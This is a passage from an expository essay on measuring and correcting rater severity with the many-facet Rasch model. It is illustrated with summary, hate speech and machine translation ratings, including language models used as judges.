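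The ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained the summarising models to earn high rewards from it. To test whether the skill carried over to news, the researchers had raters score summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

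Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources. Seventeen were language models with different training, sizes or settings. The other two were human-written reference summaries, taken from the news sites' own highlights, and "lead-3", the first three sentences of the article. The dataset has 6,312 records. OpenAI's *Code for "Learning to summarize from human feedback"* (2020) documents a format in which each record holds one rater's four scores for one summary, so there are about 25,000 scores in all.

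### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. John Linacre extended it in a 1989 doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago. In essay exams and other tests that people mark, the result also depends on the marker, so he added a term for severity. Applied to summaries, the model is:

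log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

Each term on the right is in logits, the unit of log-odds. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as coverage. A threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next, so a seven-point scale has six thresholds.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a severe one has a severity of +1. For the step from 5 to 6, the lenient rater's log-odds are 1 − 0 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a 6 is 1.6 times as probable as a 5. The severe rater's are 1 − 0 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, so a 6 is only 0.22 times as probable as a 5. Working through all six steps gives the probability of every score:

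| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 26% | 42% | 26% | 5.9 |
| Severe | 0% | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 0% | 4.0 |

The analyst has to work backwards from scores to quality. With these thresholds, a rater gives an average of 5 when quality minus severity is 1. An average of 5 therefore suggests a quality of 2 if it comes from the severe rater and 0 if it comes from the lenient one.

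The two raters differ by 1.9 points on this summary, but on an excellent one with a quality of 5, their average scores would be 6.8 and 7.0. A constant offset would overcorrect the excellent summary's scores. The Rasch model doesn't, because the same two-logit difference in severity has less effect on scores near the top of the scale.

*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) applies the model to a certification exam for technicians who prepare tissue for microscopes. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks, and the most severe judge was 0.86 logits harsher than the most lenient. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 in total and another scored 33, but their estimated abilities were almost equal (0.43 and 0.41) because the first had harsher judges. With a pass mark of 30, only the second would have passed.

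Like the video model, this one assumes that a rater's severity is constant. Eckes found some support for this in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, a study of a German language exam whose raters differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings.

### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

The basic model uses the same thresholds for all raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version with separate thresholds for each rater, so it can also capture centrality, the habit of giving ratings near the middle of the scale.

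Their description of centrality contradicts itself. They write that raters who avoid high or low scores have thresholds closer together, but then treat a large standard deviation of a rater's thresholds as a sign of centrality.

In the model, a rater who hardly ever gives a 1 or a 7 must have a very low first threshold and a very high last threshold. Raters who avoid the ends of the scale therefore have thresholds that are more spread out.

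The next table compares two raters of equal severity. The central rater's thresholds are three times as far apart as the other's:

| Rater | Thresholds | Chance of a 7 for a good summary (+2) | Average for a good summary (+2) | Average for a poor summary (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | −1.0, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 68% | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Central | −3.0, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8, 3.0 | 15% | 5.6 | 2.4 |

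The central rater's scores for the good and the poor summary differ by 3.2 points, while the other rater's differ by 5.2. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, also conclude that a central rater's lower thresholds drop, the higher ones rise, and their standard deviation grows. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's measure is therefore right, but they are wrong to describe the thresholds as closer together, since they are farther apart.

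Six thresholds per rater are a lot to estimate. Eckes and Jin used a simpler model by Kuan-Yu Jin and Wen-Chung Wang, which multiplies a shared set of thresholds by one number per rater. In the example, that number would be 1 for the first rater and 3 for the central one. *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) describes a study in which correcting for centrality moved examinees by an average of about five ranks in a writing test and three in a speaking test. In the paper's own simulations, the standard deviation of the thresholds identified central raters best when each rater scored many people on many criteria.

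### Linkage

The model can compare two raters only if they scored some of the same summaries or are connected through other raters. As with the video scores, each unconnected group has its own undetermined constant, because adding the same amount to all its severities and qualities doesn't change the predicted scores.

One way to check for this problem is to draw a dot for each rater and connect any two who scored the same summary. If the drawing falls into separate pieces, the model can't compare the severity of raters in different pieces. Software may still produce estimates, typically by assuming that every rater got a random sample of summaries, which is reasonable if the summaries were assigned at random.

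Linacre and colleagues linked the judges without having any work scored twice. They divided the tissue exam into three groups of five tasks, gave each candidate a different judge for each group, and varied the combination of judges from candidate to candidate. Each candidate's ability is the same across the three groups, so it connects the three judges who scored that candidate.

This method doesn't work for the OpenAI ratings, because the same rater scored a summary on all four criteria. The direct links between raters come from the 371 summaries that at least two people scored, about 6% of the total. Each rater still has about 50 shared summaries on average, which should be enough to compare 15 people.

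### What the reanalysis found

On those 371 summaries, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. The many ratings of 7 partly explain these low values.

When two raters disagreed on accuracy, their scores usually differed by two or more points (23% of all cases) rather than exactly one (9%). The instructions probably explain this unusual pattern. A summary with any unsupported statement could get at most a 5, so a rater who noticed an invented detail would give a 5 or less, while one who missed it would give a 7. A severity term can't correct such disagreements because they depend on what each rater noticed.

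Most raters had a severity near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 stood out most, combining severity with very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend examining this rater more closely, which seems sensible, but we can't tell from the model who was right. In a panel that gives 7s so freely, a rater who rarely does may be avoiding hard decisions or may be the only one applying the instructions strictly. Stiennon and colleagues scored a small set of summaries themselves before writing the instructions, and comparing Rater 10's scores with theirs could help distinguish these explanations.

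The adjustment changed the ranking of the sources considerably. In the raw averages, the best model was T5, trained on news summaries, which ranked between lead-3 and the human-written references. The second-best model was a supervised OpenAI model, also trained on news summaries, and the third was the larger of two models trained on human feedback (6.7 billion parameters). After the adjustment, both the larger and the smaller (1.3 billion) human-feedback models ranked above all other models and the references.

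This is a large change, especially for the smaller model. Stiennon and colleagues' raw averages for overall quality were 5.54 for the references, 5.25 for the larger human-feedback model and 4.86 for the smaller one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources looked strong only because lenient raters scored them, while others looked weak because their raters were unusually harsh or unusually prone to scoring near the middle of the scale.

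### Do the adjusted scores share one scale?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources, which makes their ranking hard to interpret. Each model has its own undetermined constant, just as each unconnected group of raters does, and the analyst has to fix all 19 constants by convention. A single model for all sources would have only one such constant, which would not affect the ranking.

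A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Sources X and Y both have a quality of 1. Raters P, Q and R have severities of −1, 0 and +1, respectively. P and Q score X, and Q and R score Y.

| Method | Estimated quality of X | Estimated quality of Y |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both sources | 1 | 1 |
| Separate models, severities average zero within each source | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate models, qualities average zero within each source | 0 | 0 |

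The single model gives the right answer because Q scored both sources, which links them. Under the first convention for separate models, Y still looks one logit worse than X because its raters were harsher. The adjustment removes differences between raters within each source but not the difference between the two panels. Q also appears severe on X (+0.5) and lenient on Y (−0.5), although Q was equally severe on both. Under the second convention, the two sources would tie even if one were much better.

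Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't report which convention they used. They explain the rise of the larger human-feedback model by the severity and centrality of its raters, in particular Rater 10. But if severities average zero within every source, no source can have a severe panel. If qualities average zero instead, the raters of a poor source will look severe because the statistical model attributes the low scores to them. Rater 10's thresholds could also differ between sources, so the same score from that rater could count for more in one source than in another.

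Splitting the data also weakens the linkage. The 371 shared summaries average about 20 per source, or two or three per rater if all 15 raters scored the source. With the thresholds from the first example, a severity estimate based on so few shared summaries would have a standard error of at least about 0.5 logits, which is large compared with the 0.86 logits between the most severe and most lenient judges in the tissue exam. Each rater also has only 22 records per source on average for estimating six thresholds, and most raters rarely used the low scores.

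The many 7s also make quality harder to estimate. If a summary gets a 7 on all four criteria, its scores put no upper limit on its quality, so the software has to pull the estimate back towards some average. A source's adjusted score may depend heavily on how the software does this.

It is also unclear whether harsh raters could have caused such a large gap in the raw scores. The smaller human-feedback model scored 0.68 points below the references on overall quality. If severe raters scored 1.5 points lower than everyone else, their share of the records would have to be 45 percentage points higher for that model than for the references to produce this gap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which would make severity affect every source about equally. However, the dataset has only about ten records per article, so many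 raters must have scored fewer than 19.

Length may also explain the gap. The larger human-feedback model's summaries averaged 175 characters and the references averaged 314, and shorter summaries cover less. Among that model's own summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher, so about 33 more characters might have closed the 0.29-point gap. If raters marked these summaries down for leaving things out, correcting for rater severity should not remove the gap.

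Beating the reference summaries is also easier than it sounds. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which raters scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. The reference omitted a key point in 13 of them, often because the news site had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. It contained information that was not in the article in ten.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the source as a facet but could not estimate that model, probably because every summary belongs to exactly one source. Raising a source's quality by 1 and lowering the quality of each of its summaries by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so the model can't separate source quality from summary quality.

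An analyst could instead fit one model without a source facet to all 6,312 records, with a single severity and set of thresholds for each rater, and then average the estimated qualities by source. This assumes that each rater is equally severe towards all sources, which may be false, since raters of hate speech can be more severe when a comment targets certain groups. An even easier check is to compare two sources only where the same rater scored both summaries of an article, because the rater's severity then largely cancels out. The public data include a code for each rater, so anyone could do this. Assigning the same raters to all systems would have avoided much of the problem.

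Until someone runs such a check, the new ranking is weak evidence that the human-feedback models write better summaries than the references. The estimates of individual raters are more useful, because Raters 4, 10 and 12 also stand out in the raw scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use language models to score summaries and essays, and the same methods can measure how severely those models score. Fitting separate Rasch models is less of a problem when everyone rates the same items. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people and another to 17 small language models, all scoring the same 1,600 news summaries. They then correlated the two sets of quality estimates, which works even if the two Rasch models have different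 zero points.

The correlation was only 0.37. Comparing just the three human experts with the seven largest language models raised the rank correlation to 0.69. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may well do better.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far scores departed from their statistical model's predictions after accounting for severity. People's and language models' scores departed from the predictions on different summaries. Language models' scores were especially erratic on factual consistency, which requires checking a summary against the article, while people's were more erratic on coherence. Correcting for severity would not remove these differences.

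In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score the same 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

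On four sets of English essays, the average scores of the most severe and most lenient of 11 language models differed by 15–33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on the fairer measure of standard deviation, the models' spread is still 8 to 15 times as large. If each "rater" in the human data was several people, as is common in large testing programmes, their individual differences would partly average out and the true ratio would be smaller.

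A language model's severity can also change abruptly with an update. Scores fell by an average of 133 points from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so if a school switched versions, its students would appear to get much worse. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays with each new version would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

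Correcting severity helps most when scores have to meet a fixed standard. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on one severe judge's scores. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed on the judge's scores and failed on the human scores. The offset corrected the judge's average, but the judge still disagreed with the human scores about which essays were good.

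## Hate speech ratings: severity that depends on who is targeted

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one severity for everything they rate. That may not be enough for hate speech, because a rater may be quick to see hate in comments about one group and slow to see it in similar comments about another. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a dataset that can be used to estimate both how severe raters are overall and how their severity varies with the group targeted. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset's 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and its 11,143 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Raters answered ten survey questions about each comment.

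### From ten answers to one score

A rater first judges how positive or negative a comment's sentiment is, then says which groups, if any, it is about. The other questions ask whether the comment is respectful, insulting or humiliating; whether it attacks or defends the group, presents it as inferior or dehumanises it; and whether it calls for violence or genocide, or counts as hate speech. Most questions have five possible answers. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) combines the answers with the many-facet Rasch model, treating the questions as criteria. The questions' estimated difficulties ran from −2.62 logits for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, so a comment has to be far more hateful for raters to say it calls for genocide than for them to rate its sentiment as negative.

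For simplicity, suppose there are only four yes-or-no questions: dehumanising (difficulty 0.61), hate speech (0.86), violence (2.22) and genocide (3.11). For a comment with a score of 1.68, a rater with zero severity has a 74%, 69%, 37% and 19% chance, respectively, of saying yes. These probabilities add up to an expected two yeses, so if this rater says yes twice, the estimated score is 1.68. If a rater with a severity of +1 said yes twice, the estimate would be 2.68, and for a rater with a severity of −1 it would be 0.68.

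A severe rater gives low scores, as on other scales, but on a hate speech scale a low score means little hate. A severe rater is therefore less likely than other raters to call a comment hateful, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by a severe moderator.

Each rater got 26 comments. Six came from a reference set of 70 that ranged from supportive to genocidal, and about four raters would see each of the other 20. These overlaps linked all the raters in a single network. Giving everyone a similar range of comments also guards against the range effects that shifted where people drew the line between blue and green.

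Kennedy and colleagues removed some raters, including those whose answers were much more random or more uniform than the model predicted, those who rarely noticed that a comment was about any group, and those with extreme severities. This left 7,619 people.

### How widely raters differ

Kennedy and colleagues show the raters' severities only as a histogram, but we can make a rough estimate of the spread from their reliability of 0.94. At that reliability, real differences make up 94% of the variance in the severity estimates and estimation error 6%, so the real standard deviation is about four times the standard error. The researchers expected about 18 of a rater's 26 comments to be about some group, which gives 180 answers at ten per comment. If each answer is as informative as the answer to a yes/no question that the rater is equally likely to answer either way, the standard error is 1/√(180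 × 0.25) = 0.15 logits and the severities have a standard deviation of about 0.6. A rater one standard deviation more severe than average then has 0.55 times the average rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers.

The reliability estimate is probably somewhat too high because it treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent. Someone who finds a comment insulting will usually find it disrespectful too. Removing raters with extreme severities also narrowed the spread of severities.

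Comment scores have a standard deviation of about 2.1 logits, much larger than the 0.6 for rater severity. The average severity of four raters has a standard deviation of 0.6/√4 = 0.3, so correcting for severity moves a typical comment by about 0.3 logits. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* reports that Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 on the original answers to every question. Severity differences of this size can explain only a small part of that disagreement.

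### A text model that allows for severity

Kennedy and colleagues then trained neural networks to score new comments from their text. One version directly predicted the final score, from which the Rasch model had removed the effect of rater severity. Another predicted each rater's ten answers from the text and the rater's severity, and the researchers converted these answers into a score. With severity as an input, the network can fit a severe rater's low answers without treating the text as less hateful.

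The best direct version had a typical error of 1.08 logits, compared with 1.56 for Google's toxicity scores (rescaled to fit) and 2.06 for always guessing the average. Predicting the ten answers was almost as accurate, at 1.12, and also showed which features gave a comment its score.

This comparison doesn't include the same network trained on unadjusted ratings, so it doesn't measure how much the severity correction helped. The correction probably helped little for a typical comment, because it moves a score by 0.3 logits and the network's error is more than three times that.

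### A rater with no offset can still distort a comparison

Differential rater functioning means that a rater is more severe on one group of items than on another. It is a rater-by-item pattern that follows the groups. Suppose that comments about groups A and B are equally hateful, and that a rater with zero severity would call half of each hate speech:

| Rater | Severity on comments about A | Severity on comments about B | Average severity | Calls A comments hate speech | Calls B comments hate speech |
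|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Q | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| R | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Q's average severity is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. An analyst with only Q's ratings would conclude that comments about B are 1.6 logits more hateful, and would become more confident with more ratings from Q.

The correction is misleading when the batch is unbalanced. If 15 of Q's comments are about A and five are about B, Q's estimated severity is about (15 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.8)/20 = 0.4. Adding 0.4 to the scores halves the error for A but raises the error for B from 0.8 to 1.2, and the gap between the groups is still 1.6.

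If P, Q and R all rate every comment, their leans cancel out. But if everyone on the panel rated like Q, that lean would stay in the comments' scores, like a bias shared by all the viewers in a video test.

### Do raters judge comments about their own group differently?

One way to find leans is to estimate each rater's severity separately for each targeted group. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) did this for eight social groups. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to the Berkeley corpus, comparing raters' severity on comments about Black people with their severity on comments about white people.

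They calculated a lean for each of 4,276 raters by subtracting the rater's severity on comments about Black people from their severity on comments about white people. A positive lean means that the rater is quicker to see hate in comments about Black people. The median was 0.35 logits for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. As odds ratios, these are 1.42 and 0.97. For the median Black rater, in other words, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 42% higher when the comment was about a Black person, after allowing for how hateful the comment was. (One sentence in the paper calls raters "more lenient" towards comments about their own group, but its results show the opposite.)

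More than 80% of the corpus's raters are white, and any lean that most raters share ends up in the comments' scores. The typical white rater will therefore have a lean near zero almost automatically, so this isn't evidence that white raters are even-handed. The difference between the two medians, 0.38 logits, is more meaningful. If an all-Black panel replaced an all-white one, the scores of comments about Black people would rise by about that much relative to the scores of comments about white people. This is just under a fifth of the standard deviation of comment scores, enough to matter for borderline comments but not for most others.

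The individual leans varied widely within both groups, but much of this variation must be chance. The data contain 7,333 ratings of comments about white people and 19,686 of comments about Black people, so the 4,276 raters judged on average at most 1.7 comments about white people and 4.6 about Black people. By the same rough calculation as before, one person's lean would have a standard error of nearly 0.6 logits. When Sachdeva and colleagues instead used a single model with a term for each combination of rater and target group, most of the terms were not significantly different from zero.

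They therefore also estimated leans for whole groups of raters, using 55,603 ratings of comments about any racial group. With eight groups of raters and eight of targets, this takes only 64 terms. Most groups were more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. The evidence is strong for white and Black raters (p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0007). It is weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern raters, whose p-values of about 0.02 would not be significant after correcting for testing eight groups. Latinx raters showed no significant effect, although they provided plenty of ratings.

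Ratings also varied with traits other than race. In comments about Black people, liberals, women, and non-religious and queer raters tended to see more hate than conservatives, men, and Christian and straight raters did.

### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same ten questions to nine language models. To put them on the human scale, they fixed the scores of the 70 reference comments and the difficulties of the questions at the values estimated from people, then estimated each language model's severity:

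| Language model | Severity (logits) | Odds of the more hateful answer, relative to a rater with zero severity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 |

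All nine language models were more inclined to see hate than the median person. If human severities have a standard deviation of about 0.6, most of the models are well within the normal human range, while Llama is about two standard deviations from the average. Across a larger set of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, and so closer to people (a correlation of 0.52 with an index of general capability).

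The language models' severity depends on the question, so a single overall severity describes them poorly. Of the 90 combinations of language model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were even more likely than predicted to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, 65% of people said that a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models read the most serious questions literally but call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes the latter, but did not test this.

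A severity estimate for a language model applies to a particular prompt. When the researchers reversed the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, most of the models became more severe, though the change was significant only for the four least capable: Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama. The reversal divided MiniMax's odds of giving the more hateful answer by 1.31 and GPT-OSS's by 1.84. The larger effect, about 0.61 logits, would move GPT-OSS from −0.76 to −0.15, making it about as severe as GPT-5.4 was with the original order. Asking one question at a time lowered MiniMax's severity from −0.40 to −1.03, but six of the other models changed by less than 0.2.

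Nine language models rated 5,990 comments about 14 groups. In 82 of the 126 pairings of model and group, the model rated comments about the group as significantly more or less hateful than its overall severity predicted. All nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally gave lower ratings than predicted, and the less capable ones gave higher ratings. Because there were so many ratings, some of the significant differences may be small.

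These leans are relative to the human panel, which has leans of its own. If the human raters tended to overlook hate against Muslims, an even-handed language model would seem too quick to find it. The results show that people and language models differ in how they treat some groups relative to others, but not which of them is even-handed.

### When one offset per rater is enough

A single offset per rater is enough if all the comments are about the same group, because a rater's lean is then part of their severity. It is also a reasonable approximation for a mixed set when several randomly assigned raters judge each comment and their leans differ. If leans have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the average lean of four raters has a standard deviation of only 0.15.

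It is not enough for comparing groups, such as finding which one receives the most hateful comments, when the panel as a whole may lean toward harsher or milder ratings for some groups. It is also not enough when one language model labels everything, because no other rater's lean can offset its own. Averaging several language models won't help much if they lean the same way, as all nine did on comments about Muslims.

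Estimating a separate offset for each group takes far more ratings. Suppose we want to detect a 0.35-logit difference between one rater's offsets for two groups, with a standard error half that size. If ten answers about a comment carry as much information as ten evenly split yes/no answers, the rater has to judge about 26 comments about each group, which is a whole batch per group. The real number is higher because the ten answers overlap. A rater working at the corpus's median pace of 49 minutes per batch would need about six and a half hours to cover eight groups.

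The comments about each targeted group also need to link the raters. The reference set in the Berkeley corpus links all raters' overall severity, but it covers only some of the groups, and each rater saw just six of its comments.

When each person has rated too few comments, analysts can estimate leans for groups of raters, as Sachdeva and colleagues did, or shrink each person's lean towards their group's average. Both approaches can misjudge someone who differs from the rest of their group. Language models can rate thousands of comments about every targeted group, so the amount of data is rarely a problem for them.

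Collecting more ratings from the same panel can't reveal a bias that all its raters share. An analyst could test for such a bias by showing raters pairs of comments that differ only in the group they name. But the same words can be more hateful when aimed at one group than at another, so someone would first have to decide which pairs should get equal scores.

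## Translation ratings: assigning raters so that their differences cancel

Estimating how severely each rater judges each kind of item takes many ratings. Researchers who only need to rank systems can often avoid this estimation by choosing who rates what. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how much that choice matters for machine translation.

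The researchers, all at Google, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from the 2022 campaign of WMT, a yearly conference whose organisers have people rank competing translation systems. They had 181 English texts, with 15 translations of each into German and 13 into Chinese. One translation of each text in each language was by a human translator, who is counted as a "system" here. Seven professional translators rated the German and six rated the Chinese. For each text, the same three people rated every translation into a given language.

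### From marked errors to scores

The raters marked each error in a translation, chose a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and classed the error as major or minor. A formula then added up the penalty points for each segment, usually one sentence. A system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better.

Suppose a major error counts for 5 penalty points and a minor one for 1. Two raters find the same two errors in a sentence. The first calls both minor and the second calls one of them major, so the sentence gets 2 points from the first and 6 from the second. Riley and colleagues suspect that most differences between their raters were of this kind, and that few came from raters doing the task wrongly.

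Such differences can easily affect a ranking. The best German system averaged 0.81 points and the second best 0.98. With the weights above, a rater who marked one error as major instead of minor in every 24 segments would raise a system's average by 0.17 points, the same as the gap between these two systems.

The raters also ranked the systems differently. On a single text, two raters' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Over all the texts that two raters shared, tau rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.69 means two raters put about 85% of the pairs of systems in the same order.

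Riley and colleagues conclude that the Chinese raters agreed more than the German raters about the systems overall but less about individual texts. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Two Chinese raters in the same group shared about 90 texts, while two German raters with any texts in common shared only about 25 or 50, so the German rankings were noisier.

### Would a repeat give the same ranking?

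Nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so Riley and colleagues measured whether a study would give the same answer if someone repeated it. Their measure, stable ranking probability, compares pairs of studies with the same design. A pair counts as stable if every statistically significant difference in one study points the same way in the other, whether or not it is significant there:

stable ranking probability = stable ordered pairs of studies / all ordered pairs of studies

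For example, suppose one study finds A and B significantly better than C. A repeat that ranks them B, A, C counts as stable, because the first study found no significant difference between A and B. Ranking them A, C, B would not count as stable, because it puts C above B.

The measure is strict. If a study finds 60 significant differences and each has an independent 99% chance of pointing the same way in a repeat, the chance that all 60 do is only 0.99⁶⁰ = 55%. However, a very weak design could also look stable, because a study with no significant differences can't be contradicted. This probably mattered little here, since many pairs of systems were so far apart that almost every study could separate them, and about a dozen other measures supported the same conclusions.

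The researchers simulated the repeats. For each design, they typically created 250 studies by choosing which of the three existing ratings of each translation to use. Two simulated studies of the same texts therefore share about a third of their ratings, and all the studies draw on the same few raters. Real repeats with new ratings would probably agree less often, so the results are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often real repeats would agree.

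### Who rates what

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations:

- The same rater rates every system's translation of a text.
- Each rater gets equal shares from all the systems, but possibly from different texts.
- There is no constraint, so one rater may get more translations from some systems than from others.

Suppose systems A and B are equally good and each deserves 2 penalty points on each of two texts, a news report and a social media post. Rater P gives exactly the deserved penalties. Rater Q adds 1 point to everything and another 2 to the post because Q dislikes informal writing.

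| Assignment | P rates | Q rates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater for each text | A and B on the report | A and B on the post | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal shares | A on the report, B on the post | B on the report, A on the post | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| No constraint | B on both texts | A on both texts | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When Q rates equal shares of both systems' translations, Q's general harshness adds a point to each system's total and cancels, but Q's dislike of informal writing counts only against A. With no constraint on who rates what, both count against A. When one person rates both translations of a text, their reaction to the text affects both scores equally, so it cancels along with their harshness.

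The unequal averages in the table come from unlucky draws. Other draws would favour A, and the chance differences average out over many texts. Same-rater assignment removes these two differences even when there are few texts. It doesn't remove the effect of a rater preferring one system's style, or of a rater noticing an error in one translation and missing it in another.

In the simulations, same-rater assignment produced far more stable rankings than unconstrained assignment. For German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. Equal shares also helped a lot, but generally less than same-rater assignment. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend same-rater assignment, which is also simple to organise.

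### How to divide the work

On many rating platforms, fast workers can do most of the ratings in a study. Riley and colleagues simulated more and less even workloads. Results were more stable with equal workloads for German, but with very unequal workloads for Chinese.

Their explanation is that Chinese raters who each judged a large block of texts produced similar rankings, whereas rankings based on smaller shares were noisier. The simulation may also have favoured unequal workloads. The Chinese texts were split into two halves, each with its own three raters. In the most uneven studies, essentially one person rated each half, so only 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of raters were possible. About one pair of studies in nine would then have contained nearly the same ratings and agreed almost automatically.

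Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce noise. Equal workloads also limit the influence of any one rater's taste for a particular system's style.

### Standardising each rater's scores

A common correction is to turn each rater's scores into z-scores:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Standardising each rater's scores gives every rater a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation*, Ma, Edunov and Auli (2021) shuffled the translations so that each rater scored a similar number from each system, then standardised the scores.

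With same-rater assignment, subtracting each rater's mean can't change the ranking, for the same reason that subtracting viewers' biases left the averages unchanged in fully crossed video tests. Any benefit of standardisation must come from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose rater P's scores put A ahead by 1 point, and rater Q, whose penalties are twice as large, puts B ahead by 2 points on an equal number of other texts. B wins the plain average by half a point only because Q uses bigger numbers, and after standardisation A and B tie.

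Riley and colleagues compared z-scores with unadjusted scores and two other corrections. One multiplied each rater's scores so that all raters had the same mean. The other also gave more weight to raters who had marked more errors, on the theory that careful experts find more of the real errors.

Z-scores gave the most stable results with same-rater assignment and equal workloads, but the gain was modest, and for German it almost disappeared in large studies. Z-scores helped much more when workloads were very unequal or when there was no constraint on who rated what. In the unconstrained studies, equalising the means helped slightly less than z-scores, and weighting by the number of errors helped little. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly because they help most in studies that don't follow their other advice.

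### When standardising does harm

Standardising can also erase real differences. Suppose two raters are equally severe and score translations from 0 to 100. One sees only a good system and the other only a poor one:

| Rater | System | Scores | Mean | Standardised scores | Standardised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | good | 80, 90, 100 | 90 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Q | poor | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |

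The systems differed by 30 points before the correction and tie after it. The correction treats Q's lower mean as a sign of severity, but Q's mean is lower here because Q rated worse translations. Without linkage, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

When the imbalance is partial, subtracting each rater's mean removes part of the gap between the systems. If three-quarters of P's translations come from the good system and three-quarters of Q's from the poor one, their means are 82.5 and 67.5, and subtracting them shrinks the gap from 30 points to 22.5. With an even mix, the gap stays at 30 points. In the three-quarters case, an analyst could recover the whole gap by estimating the raters' offsets and the systems' quality together, because both raters scored both systems.

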